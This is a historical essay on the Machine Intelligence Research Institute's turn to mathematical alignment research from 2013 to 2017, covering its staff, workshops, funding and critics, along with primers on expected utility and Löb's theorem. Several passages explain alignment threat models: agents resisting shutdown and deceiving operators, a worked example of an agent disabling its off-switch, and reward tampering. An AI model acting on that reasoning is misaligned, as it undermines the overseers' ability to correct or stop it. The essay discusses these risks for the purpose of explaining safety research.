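# MIRI's turn to mathematical research on AI alignment, 2014–2017

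## What was MIRI, and what must a reader know first?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than people. From 2013 to 2017 much of its work consisted of mathematical definitions and theorems about how an idealised agent should reason, decide and accept correction. Its researchers hoped these results would help with alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Few other people worked on that problem full-time, and outside reviewers had trouble judging the value of the mathematics.

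### The institute before 2013

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The name refers to I. J. Good's 1965 idea that machines smart enough to improve themselves would find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Later authors renamed it the singularity, according to *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues.

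By MIRI's own later account, its founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this completely wrong, and the institute turned to the alignment problem around 2003. The change was more gradual than that date suggests. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, June 2001) had already defined "Friendly AI" as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerned outward behaviour and left the internal design open, but Yudkowsky ruled out any design that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such a design would fail in the long run. In its later mathematical work, MIRI kept the requirement that methods still work when the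 system is much smarter than its makers.

For the rest of the decade the institute was better known for essays and events than for technical results. Yudkowsky wrote "the Sequences", a long series of blog posts on rationality, and in 2009 started the discussion site LessWrong. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference. The institute stayed outside mainstream academia. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation, reviewed and funded MIRI in 2016 and 2017 and found few people with the right background to judge MIRI's research. It also credited the institute with writing about alignment in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid the subject much attention.

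In December 2012 Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit. As part of the deal the institute agreed to change its name, and it became MIRI on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers had told it they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". The plainer name also suited the institute's turn towards technical research, which was already under way.

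### The alignment problem as MIRI put it

MIRI set out its case in its first research agenda, which it later called agent foundations. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that artificial agents would not share humanity's evolutionary history, so nobody should expect them to lust for power or to have a human sense of fairness or compassion. But more resources help with nearly any goal, a point the agenda takes from Stephen Omohundro's work on the basic drives of AI systems, and humans already use many of those resources. An agent is also less able to achieve its current goal if someone switches it off or rewrites the goal, so it has a reason to prevent both, and to deceive its operators where deception helps.

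Their example is a superintelligent system that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere and kidnapping people to test treatments on. Its makers meant "cure cancer without doing anything bad", but that goal depends on shared human knowledge that nobody has fully written down. More intelligence would not fix the mismatch. People can learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure for reproduction and still see nothing wrong with contraceptives. An AI system could understand exactly what its makers intended and have no motive to do it.

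The argument is about an agent that compares plans by how well they serve a goal and takes the best one. If advanced AI systems work differently, the conclusion needs a different argument. So it matters exactly what taking the best plan means.

### Expected utility

Expected utility theory is the usual answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. A probability function gives each possible state of the world a number between 0 and 1. To find the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

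EU(action) = Σ P(state) × U(outcome of the action in that state)

The agent then takes the action with the highest total.

A walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Walking without it has a utility of 10 if the day is dry, because the walker's hands are free, and 0 if it rains. Carrying it has a utility of 8 on a dry day and 6 in the rain. With a 30% chance of rain, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, and leaving it at home has 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain is below 25%, the walker should leave it at home.

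The same calculation shows why an agent might resist shutdown. Suppose an agent assigns utility 10 to a finished task and 0 to an unfinished one, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off before it finishes. Leaving the switch alone has expected utility 8. If disabling the switch reduces utility by 1, doing so has expected utility 9. The agent therefore disables the switch, even though its utility function contains no term for survival.

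Philosophers dispute whether the theory covers all rational preferences. The encyclopedia lists infinite values, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion as the main challenges. The formula also depends on what would happen if the agent took each action, including those it will not take. Soares and Fallenstein worried about this part, because they thought no existing theory defined it properly.

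### Proof systems and their limits

Many of MIRI's papers study agents that act on formal proofs. A formal system consists of a fixed list of starting statements, called axioms, and fixed rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite chain of such steps, which a computer can check one by one. Peano arithmetic, or PA, is a standard system for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a symbol S for "the number after", so 1 is written S0 and 2 is written SS0. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 uses both. The second of these turns S0 + S0 into S(S0 + 0), and the first turns that into SS0.

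Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, which lets arithmetic express claims about them. Soares and Fallenstein describe a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes, and note that some sentence of PA is true exactly when the ball lands in the top one. Similarly, PA has a formula that means "PA proves P", so it can express claims about its own proofs. Nobody at MIRI supposed that a real AI system would reason only by proof. In *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, LaVictoire (2015) compared starting with systems that do to searching first under the streetlight, because theorems about them are easier to prove, and randomness and limits on computation can be added later.

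A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true.

By **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem**, a consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). For example, PA can express the sentence "PA has no proof of 0 = 1", and mathematicians generally believe it, but PA cannot prove it unless PA is inconsistent. Adding the sentence to PA as a new axiom gives a stronger system that can prove PA's consistency but not its own.

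**Löb's theorem.** In 1952 Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts how Martin Löb answered three years later with a result that holds for any sentence P:

If PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", then PA proves P.

The inner conditional amounts to "PA is reliable about P". By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only for statements P that it already proves. To justify trust in its own proofs case by case, it would have to prove it for every P. Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, uses the false sum 1 + 2 = 5 as an example. A proof in PA of "if PA proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" would be reassuring, but if PA had such a proof, it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5.

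Gödel's second theorem follows. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, the sentence "PA does not prove 0 = 1" is equivalent in PA to "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". A proof of either sentence in PA would therefore yield a proof of 0 = 1.

Löb's proof has the shape of a joke argument for Santa Claus. Consider the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose it is true. Then what it states holds, and so Santa Claus exists. But this reasoning has just established that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists, which is the sentence itself. So it is true, and there is a Santa Claus. Löb's version has provability in place of truth, and the paradox disappears. Assume that PA proves "if PA proves P, then P", and construct a sentence L that is equivalent in PA to "if PA proves L, then P". Then:

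1. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA also proves "if PA proves L, then P". PA can verify its own proof of L, so it proves "PA proves L" too. From these two it derives P.
2. PA can formalise step 1. So PA proves "if PA proves L, then PA proves P".
3. Combine this with the assumption, and PA proves "if PA proves L, then P".
4. That sentence is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
5. PA therefore proves "PA proves L", and with step 3 it proves P.

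LaVictoire explains that a 1955 theorem appears in so many papers on AI because it illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe. An AI system that acts only on proofs and plans to build an improved version of itself encounters this self-reference as soon as it tries to prove that its successor's proofs are reliable.

### Ideal prediction and ideal action

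Two older constructions gave MIRI's researchers a picture of what a mathematical account of intelligence could look like. Both assume unlimited computing power.

Ray Solomonoff published the earlier one, Solomonoff induction, in 1964. In it, a predictor sees a string of bits one at a time and predicts what follows. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be generating the string. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of its length, so simpler hypotheses count for more, and the predictor discards a program as soon as it gets a bit wrong. Suppose the string so far is 01010101. The program "repeat 01 for ever" fits, and so does "print 01 four times, then print ones for ever". If the second program is ten bits longer, it has 1/1,024 the weight of the first, so between these two the predictor strongly favours 0 as the next bit. No real computer can carry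 out the whole procedure, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever print another bit.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, adds action to prediction. On each turn, the agent receives an input that includes a reward, then chooses an output that affects what happens next. AIXI considers every program that fits the history so far, gives simpler programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. In an unfamiliar video game with two buttons and a score, it would consider every computable set of rules that fits what it has seen, and press the button it expects to lead to the most points over the whole game. It would sometimes try a button just to learn what the button does.

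Shane Legg and Hutter later used the same set-up to define a universal measure of intelligence, and Soares and Fallenstein called that measure the type of formalisation they were looking for. But they objected that the agent in these models stands outside its environment, whereas a real machine is part of the world it reasons about. They also objected that, because the reward arrives as an input, a very capable agent would probably find ways to seize control of that input, for example by tampering with the score in the video game, and neglect whatever the reward was supposed to encourage.

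### Machine learning in 2014

Neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal weights, were already advancing quickly when MIRI wrote its agenda. In 2012 a network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. By the end of 2013 the London company DeepMind had networks that learned to play several Atari games from screen pixels, and Google bought the company in January 2014. But these successes were narrow, and no network could yet hold an open-ended conversation or write a useful program from a description. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind later language models, only in 2017.

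Other approaches to general AI had supporters, including the institute itself, which had helped start the open-source project OpenCog in 2008. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group had described a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. MIRI's interest in agents that act on proofs looks less eccentric next to that design than it may today.

Soares and Fallenstein hardly discussed neural networks. They observed that a programmer cannot realistically write a rule for identifying cats in images but can specify a system that learns to, and they suggested that a machine might learn human values in a similar way. They treated smarter-than-human AI as probably decades off, and chose problems that they expected almost any sufficiently advanced system to raise, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. This was a reasonable hedge when nobody knew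 which design would succeed, but a theory general enough for every design might offer little help with the one people actually built. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers were still discussing deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, as one possible route to transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI has since written that the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected.

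### Main events, 2012–2017

Most of these dates come from Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page.

- **11 May 2012:** Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell publishes a critique of the institute and explains why GiveWell will not recommend it to donors.
- **11–18 November 2012:** The institute holds its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, with four participants.
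- **30 January 2013:** The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI.
- **13 April 2013:** MIRI announces that it will do less public outreach and more mathematical research.
- **December 2014:** MIRI publishes the agent foundations agenda.
- **June 2015:** Nate Soares succeeds Luke Muehlhauser as executive director.
- **27 July 2016:** MIRI announces "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", its second agenda.
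- **August 2016:** Open Philanthropy grants MIRI $500,000, despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed.
- **12 September 2016:** MIRI releases "Logical Induction", a paper on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.
- **4 July 2017:** MIRI says it will put relatively little work into the second agenda over the next year, after two of its researchers have left and a third has gone on leave.
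- **7 July 2017:** Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy publishes an essay on why he finds other approaches more promising than MIRI's mathematics of reliable agents.
- **October 2017:** Open Philanthropy grants MIRI $3.75 million over three years.

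## Why did MIRI turn from outreach to mathematics?

In April 2013, MIRI announced in a post titled *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI, as it still called the alignment problem (MIRI, 2013). The staff had spent dozens of hours on planning from January to March, with advice from more than 20 outsiders. MIRI had previously done research, trained people to reason better and run the Singularity Summit. By the time of the post, it had sold the Summit and a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran the training, so MIRI did only research.

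By 2013 MIRI thought it had done enough outreach and movement-building to put research first. Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, later called this a "big strategic shift" in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013), a series of self-assessments. It was partly a return to the institute's earlier focus on research. From 2000 to 2004 the institute had consisted of Yudkowsky alone, doing early research, and outreach took up most of its effort only from about 2006.

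In mid-2012, before the planning sessions, Singularity University offered to buy the Summit, and MIRI provisionally decided to do less outreach if the sale went through. Without a buyer, MIRI would have kept running the conference. The November 2012 workshop produced a new result in logic within a week. MIRI found this surprisingly productive and planned more such workshops.

### Karnofsky's critique

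Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell had published his critique of the institute on LessWrong seven months before the sale closed. It became the site's most upvoted article to date, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a short profile on the Alignment Forum.

Karnofsky (2012) argued that the institute's approach was dangerous even if it succeeded on its own terms. He estimated that the chance of catastrophe would be above 90% if the institute built an extremely powerful agent with a formal argument that its goals were safe, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. The goals, the definition of safety or the agent's picture of the world might be wrong, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment.

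Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent, by contrast, carries out the action it calculates to be best. He expected general AI to work as a tool by default, and such a tool could then help people design a safe agent. Finally, he expected specialised AI to change the world so much before general AI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would probably be irrelevant.

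The rest of the critique was about the organisation, which had few impressive endorsements and avoided tests of its own competence. In 2009, when its budget was $541,080, it had lost $118,803 to theft. It wanted a theory of Friendly AI but seemed to spend most of its time on other things, such as LessWrong posts and rationality training. It also published little for its size.

There is only weak evidence that Karnofsky prompted the change MIRI made a year later, although that last complaint reads like a description of it. He had asked for better endorsements and for useful inventions, preferably commercial ones. He expected the institute's theory to be irrelevant, so more theory was unlikely to satisfy him. The institute was already spinning off its rationality training when he wrote. Muehlhauser, who had read a draft of the critique, accepted the complaints about past competence, but commented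 under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that comprehensive changes were under way and had been speeding up since September 2011. The April 2013 strategy post does not mention the critique.

In June 2015 Soares, the new executive director, cited Karnofsky on the old institute's "obvious mistakes". But the lessons he listed were to automate routine work, address the biggest constraint first, and trust the advice of people who had done something similar. These would apply equally well to an organisation doing outreach. The critique probably pushed MIRI to manage itself better and may have made a visible research record more attractive, but none of these accounts shows that it led MIRI to choose mathematics.

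### Why less outreach

Muehlhauser doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and other groups had begun reaching out to the public. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had stepped up its public work on AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was starting to do the same. Both had the prestige of an elite university, which MIRI lacked. The Cambridge centre had already attracted wide press coverage in November 2012.

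MIRI's own experience in 2013 supported the doubt. Staff gave talks about controlling superintelligent machines at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and elsewhere, to audiences of 15 to 50. Some donations followed a talk at a summit for effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. MIRI had no specific evidence that the other talks had achieved anything beyond keeping in touch with existing supporters. It also invited journalists to two events, but neither led to a major story.

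Muehlhauser still thought outreach could be useful. When people first donated or did research for MIRI, he usually asked how they had found it. The most common answer was *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Yudkowsky was publishing online in instalments, and the second was the Sequences. Neither was mainly an appeal about AI. Muehlhauser thought they drew readers who wanted to reason better, and that such readers were more likely to do something useful once they heard the argument about AI. So MIRI planned more of this indirect outreach for 2014, including more time for Yudkowsky to write fiction. Karnofsky had complained about this kind of writing. Muehlhauser's informal survey suggests that it was better at recruiting than Karnofsky supposed, although the survey covered only people who had come to MIRI and did not measure what else the same effort might have achieved.

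### Why mathematics

MIRI could have reduced outreach without turning to mathematics, because it also did expository research, which explained existing ideas, and strategic research on how AI was likely to develop and what people could do about it. It expected further introductions to the subject to add little once the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published his book on superintelligence. It still valued strategic research, and one staff member, Carl Shulman, was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it.

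Muehlhauser wrote that strategic research was hard to buy because few people had both the knowledge and the analytic ability to do it, and newcomers could not easily catch up when most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly. MIRI's work in 2013 partly confirmed this. It published papers, blog posts and 16 interviews with experts, but found that they barely changed its views on the big questions. Muehlhauser guessed that it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to find evidence favouring one answer over another by two to one, enough to raise someone's confidence from 50% to 67%. But much of the unwritten analysis belonged to MIRI and its Oxford collaborators, so they had helped make the subject hard to enter and could have made it easier by writing that analysis up.

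Muehlhauser made the same complaint about philosophical problems, such as how to work out what people would want if they knew more. Nobody knew how to state these precisely. He hoped they would eventually turn into mathematics, as Claude Shannon had turned the vague idea of information into a quantity in 1948. Some problems were already precise enough to work on, and he gave the example of the Löbian obstacle, the limit that Löb's theorem puts on an agent's trust in a successor with the same proof system. He also thought MIRI had an advantage here, because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical side of Friendly AI.

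His most distinctive argument was that academics could take up mathematical problems more easily than strategic research. Strategic research crosses several disciplines and rests on assumptions that many researchers reject, such as those about how AI systems will come to have goals. But a mathematician with the right background can quickly understand a precise problem and enjoy working on it without sharing any of MIRI's worries.

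As evidence, he pointed to the result from the November workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presented work by Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent formal language that can express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence amounting to "this sentence is false". The draft described a "loophole". A system can assign probabilities to its own sentences, and describe those probabilities to any precision short of exact, without contradiction. Within hours, several professional mathematicians had commented on the draft, including Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

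This shows that an eminent mathematician could follow the problem and found it worth a remark, but not that he would spend months working on it, as MIRI needed people to do. The announcement on LessWrong, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, warned that the Löbian obstacle remained, and that the theory still needed a version a computer could specify and a worked-out example of an agent that modifies itself. The attention did impress supporters, one of whom wrote beneath the announcement that the interest from Gowers and the mathematical physicist John Baez had considerably raised their confidence in MIRI's ability to do solid mathematics and attract more talent.

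The 2013 workshops were a better test, and the results were mixed. MIRI invited applications, and 23 promising applicants attended that year. MIRI had had little or no previous contact with about half of them, so the mathematics was reaching some new people. But of the 35 researchers who took part in total, only three were assistant professors or above. The workshops also led to less independent work than Muehlhauser had hoped. When he spoke to leading researchers, perhaps their most common complaint was that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or was so unclear that understanding it took more effort than they wanted to spend. Yet MIRI had chosen the programme partly because its problems were easy to state. Many graduate students were also asking MIRI for projects in strategic research, although established professors were not.

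Muehlhauser also found that by far the most new progress had come from people who were explicitly thinking about Friendly AI. MIRI found that others could work all day on something very close to the problem and produce nothing that helped solve it. If so, precise problems might attract mathematicians who did not share MIRI's worries, but those mathematicians would contribute the least. Muehlhauser still thought a broad community could do much of the work. He had found related earlier research in established fields for every open problem Yudkowsky had described, so academics could take up the problems without joining a movement.

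Another way round the difficulty was to attract people with mathematics and persuade them afterwards. Muehlhauser explained this in October 2013, in a conversation with Karnofsky and two other critics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, which MIRI (2014) later published. He wanted the cleverest people in the world to think about strategy as well, and technical problems attracted them more easily. He was starting a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's book and bringing in some of the workshop participants. He also expected that MIRI could learn some things about strategy, such as how similar the designs for a good AI are to those for a terrible one, only by trying to design a safe system.

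Yudkowsky argued more simply that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI should assemble a team to do it. He had never had much hope of approaching someone else's AI project 30 years later with results that would make it safe. He wanted the people MIRI gathered to do research, and cared much less about their influence on others. Steinhardt doubted that MIRI was gathering the right people, because he was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for this work. Karnofsky opened the meeting, more than a year after his critique, by saying that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

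### "Time to scale"

By June 2014 Muehlhauser was more confident. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) kept the previous year's direction and added a new argument for it. The university centres had succeeded with the public, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, had been raising the subject at conferences. As a result, MIRI had heard, AI researchers were starting to ask what the technical agenda was and what they and their students could do. MIRI was already developing one and planned to publish an overview, which it did that December. So other people's outreach had created at least some of the demand for MIRI's mathematics. This supports the division of labour that Muehlhauser had proposed in 2013, but not the idea that mathematics would attract academics without outreach.

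The plan also called for holding workshops mostly for people who already knew the research, and preparing tutorials for everyone else. Newcomers had found it difficult to contribute at workshops, and needed better tutorials and more time with the problems. A year earlier Muehlhauser had expected any mathematician with the right background to understand a precise problem very quickly. He may have been right, but understanding a problem is easier than making progress on it, so MIRI could not simply state its problems and wait for solutions.

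Muehlhauser concluded that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus and should now expand. He based this mainly on research progress, which he took as proof that the problems were tractable. MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous 13 years combined. But he had pointed out himself that 2013 was the first year it had tried to publish such research, and that Yudkowsky's earlier unpublished work amounted to far more. MIRI also had no good way to measure whether the research was helping. In December 2013 it had admitted making little progress on metrics and experiments until very recently, which Muehlhauser blamed on a shortage of executive time and his own failure to set deadlines. The new focus had produced papers and recruits, which was a reasonable basis for continuing. But "validated" was too strong a word when MIRI's own staff were the main judges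 of progress, and Karnofsky's complaint about missing feedback still applied.

### The verdict in 2016

In a public question-and-answer session in 2016, someone asked MIRI how its shift from outreach to research had worked out. MIRI answered that the research had gone well. It had hired six researchers in 2014 and 2015, and its staff were excited about their recent results. They estimated that they spent about six hours on research for every hour on outreach.

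MIRI thought its total outreach was probably still rising, although outreach was a shrinking share of its work as the research team grew. Staff now spent more of their outreach time talking to AI groups and preparing collaborations, and less on spreading ideas among intellectuals and futurists. Interest in AI risk had grown sharply, and researchers at OpenAI, Google, Berkeley and Oxford were often better placed to talk to sceptics. In 2014 and 2015 MIRI had been less sure that other groups would appear to meet the growing need. By 2016 it thought the balance between research and outreach was roughly what Muehlhauser and others had intended in 2013. MIRI (2024) later reported that, after focusing on technical problems for most of its history, it was now pursuing "a very different strategy".

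## Who did the work, and how did the institute grow?

At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. Over the next four years it hired at least 13 more researchers and engineers. Most had already worked with MIRI as workshop participants, visitors or paid collaborators.

### Workshops before hiring

In early 2013 MIRI had limited money for salaries and did not yet know how to produce this kind of mathematics efficiently, so it decided to learn from small workshops before hiring more researchers. It expected each workshop to have four to eight participants and cost about $5,000, and it could try different formats and people each time.

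At MIRI's first workshop, in November 2012, four people produced the result on probability and truth in one week. The second, in April 2013, brought together 12 people for three weeks, although only five could stay throughout. They tried as many problems as they could, to find out quickly which were tractable and who was good at them. They made the most progress on the probability result from November, Patrick LaVictoire's work on programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code, and Benja Fallenstein's approach to the Löbian obstacle.

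MIRI held four more workshops that year, each a week long and on a narrower topic. Three of them had 11 to 13 participants, more than MIRI had planned for, so those three may also have cost more than $5,000. The eight participants in the July workshop made less progress per day than those in April, and the main result was a blog post by one of them, Abram Demski. In September the participants worked on decision theory and came up with new test problems. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the November workshop in Oxford. Participants in the December workshop built on its results and wrote seven short technical reports.

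Of the 35 researchers who attended workshops in 2013, 15 had doctorates, nine of them in mathematics. Almost all were under 30. MIRI hired two of them, Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who both started in April 2014. Fallenstein had attended four workshops. Soares was working at Google when he taught himself from MIRI's list of recommended textbooks, in time for the December workshop. MIRI had seen both of them do the work before it offered them jobs, and it later hired others from the same group.

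In 2014 MIRI turned to workshops for "veterans" of the research. It held only one that year, in May, partly so that staff could write up earlier results. One product was a technical report by Yudkowsky on agents that maximise expected utility and build successors like themselves. MIRI also invited individual researchers to Berkeley for a few days or weeks, and eight came, according to its *2014 review* (2015). Three of them, Demski, Scott Garrabrant and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, later joined the staff, so the visits were at least as useful for recruitment as the May workshop.

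MIRI could not find new people through a workshop for veterans. Muehlhauser thought the research programme had grown less in 2014 than he wanted, and he mostly blamed a shortage of staff to organise recruitment. In 2015 MIRI went back to inviting newcomers. By March about 25 people had confirmed they could attend an introductory workshop, and most had never been to one before. MIRI held six workshops that summer. At the first, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about logical counterfactuals, which suppose that a computation gives an output it does not actually give. Sam Eisenstat disproved the conjecture and then a revised version. MIRI later hired them both.

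### Groups, fellows and a forum

From May 2014 MIRI also paid for workshops that other people organised, under a programme called MIRIx. MIRI (2014) offered funding to mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers, who could spend it on an evening with friends, snacks and some MIRI papers, or on several days of research into one problem. One stated aim was to find people to hire. By March 2015 MIRIx had 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one meeting. MIRI was also starting to pay the most productive participants for part-time research. Some of the groups did original work. In 2016 Evan Lloyd represented the Los Angeles group at a conference on general AI, presenting a paper on logical uncertainty that he had written with Garrabrant, Demski and others.

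The summer fellows programme was more intensive. The Center for Applied Rationality ran it for MIRI for three weeks in July 2015 to teach the skills needed for alignment research. In *2015 in review*, Malo Bourgon (2016) credited the programme and the summer workshops with leading directly to two job offers. One went to Garrabrant, who joined in December and devised logical induction the following year. Garrabrant had already visited MIRI and worked for it from outside, so the summer events confirmed an existing interest. The other went to Mihály Bárász, who had helped produce the result on probability and truth. Bárász accepted but had not started by autumn 2016, and MIRI did not name Bárász among its new staff in 2017.

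In 2015 MIRI launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a public website where researchers could post and discuss partial results. MIRI's staff and collaborators wrote 139 posts there that year. After a successful summer fundraiser, MIRI began to pay its research associates, who worked on its problems from other institutions and had mostly been volunteers. Demski, Benson-Tilsen and Garrabrant were paid associates before they joined the staff.

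### A new director

On 6 May 2015 Muehlhauser announced that he was leaving for a research position at GiveWell, where Karnofsky had written his critique of the institute three years earlier. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015), Muehlhauser explained that he loved research and had been reluctant to give up a research job when the board asked him to become director in 2011. He said he was as enthusiastic about MIRI's work as before and planned to keep advising it and donating to it.

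Muehlhauser and the board unanimously chose Soares, who took over on 1 June, about 14 months after joining the staff. Muehlhauser's reasons included Soares's technical ability, his work ethic and how quickly he learned new skills. In *Introductions*, Soares (2015) wrote that he had produced a dozen papers in the past year, half of them as main author, and that six of the dozen were for the research agenda. He had also written a study guide for students and attended six conferences. He had led a robotics team, managed two volunteer theatres and co-founded "a startup or two", but this was his first professional leadership role.

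Ten days later, in a public question-and-answer session, someone asked Soares what he would do differently. He said the biggest change at MIRI would probably be "more engagement with the academic mainstream". He thought Muehlhauser would have made the same change after enlarging the research team a little, and that he himself simply had opportunities that had not existed a year before. Bostrom's book had come out in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with risks from powerful technology, had gathered AI researchers in Puerto Rico to discuss long-term safety. Soares expected to think much more about global coordination and interested academics, and much less about particular mathematical problems.

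Soares also listed MIRI's measures of success. Most were counts: papers, conferences attended, papers written with outsiders, workshop attendees, and people outside MIRI who had produced a technical result. These would show whether MIRI was reaching academics, but not whether its research made AI safer. He admitted that progress on the core problems, the measure closest to safety, was "very fuzzy".

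### The colloquium and the academic mainstream

By mid-July 2015, two well-known AI researchers, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Bart Selman of Cornell, had become research advisers to MIRI, as it announced in *An Astounding Year* (2015). MIRI also planned to pay professors' salaries for a summer while they worked with its staff, but with help from its advisers it turned this plan into an event with more people and shorter visits.

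MIRI ran the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI with the Future of Humanity Institute in mid-2016. MIRI's accounts differ on whether it lasted three weeks or four. Over 50 researchers took part, and according to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), the series included 18 talks and three weekend workshops. The speakers included Russell and Selman, as well as Tom Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, who led the main American and international associations for AI research. Participants compared very different approaches to AI safety, and Bourgon became more optimistic about corrigibility, an agent's disposition to accept shutdown and correction, after hearing ideas from Russell's group and others.

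Turning such contacts into joint research was harder. A Berkeley centre awarded MIRI $75,000 for a project on corrigibility with Russell and a new postdoctoral researcher. MIRI could not fill the post in time, and the project never started. Russell then received a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy to set up his own research centre at Berkeley, with corrigibility among its subjects.

*2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) describes MIRI's plans to hold fewer events like the colloquium and more internal retreats, and to exchange ideas mainly with DeepMind, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. MIRI's senior staff now thought general AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, in which case the groups already working on it would matter most. MIRI had also reduced its outreach to the wider AI community after researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published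 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of research problems, in 2016. It planned to keep more of its work private, at least until late 2017. Soares handed much of the management to Bourgon and returned to research. For about two years he had kept his promise to engage with academics, but MIRI then decided that a few close relationships were more valuable.

### Staff and money

The table shows the main changes from 2013 to 2017. The figures come from MIRI's annual reviews and its 2016 and 2017 fundraiser posts. "Researchers" means full-time technical staff and excludes Soares from 2015 onward, since he became director that year.

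| Year | Joined | Left or changed role | Researchers at year's end | Raised | Budget or spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | – | 1 | about $1.6 million (to February 2014) | – |
| 2014 | Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares | – | 3 | $1.24 million | $950,000 |
| 2015 | Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch, Scott Garrabrant | Soares became director | 6 | $1.58 million | $1.65 million |
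| 2016 | Ryan Carey | – | 7 | $2.29 million | $1.73 million |
| 2017 | Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski; engineers Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton | LaVictoire and Taylor left | – | $5.85 million | just under $2.1 million |

Several of the 2017 recruits had known MIRI for years. Herreshoff had worked with Yudkowsky on Friendly AI at various times between 2003 and 2009, and Demski had first attended a workshop in 2013. The newer researchers did much of the important work. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Taylor led the second agenda, on machine learning, and Carey joined as a junior researcher to help. That agenda lost most of its staff when Taylor and LaVictoire left in 2017.

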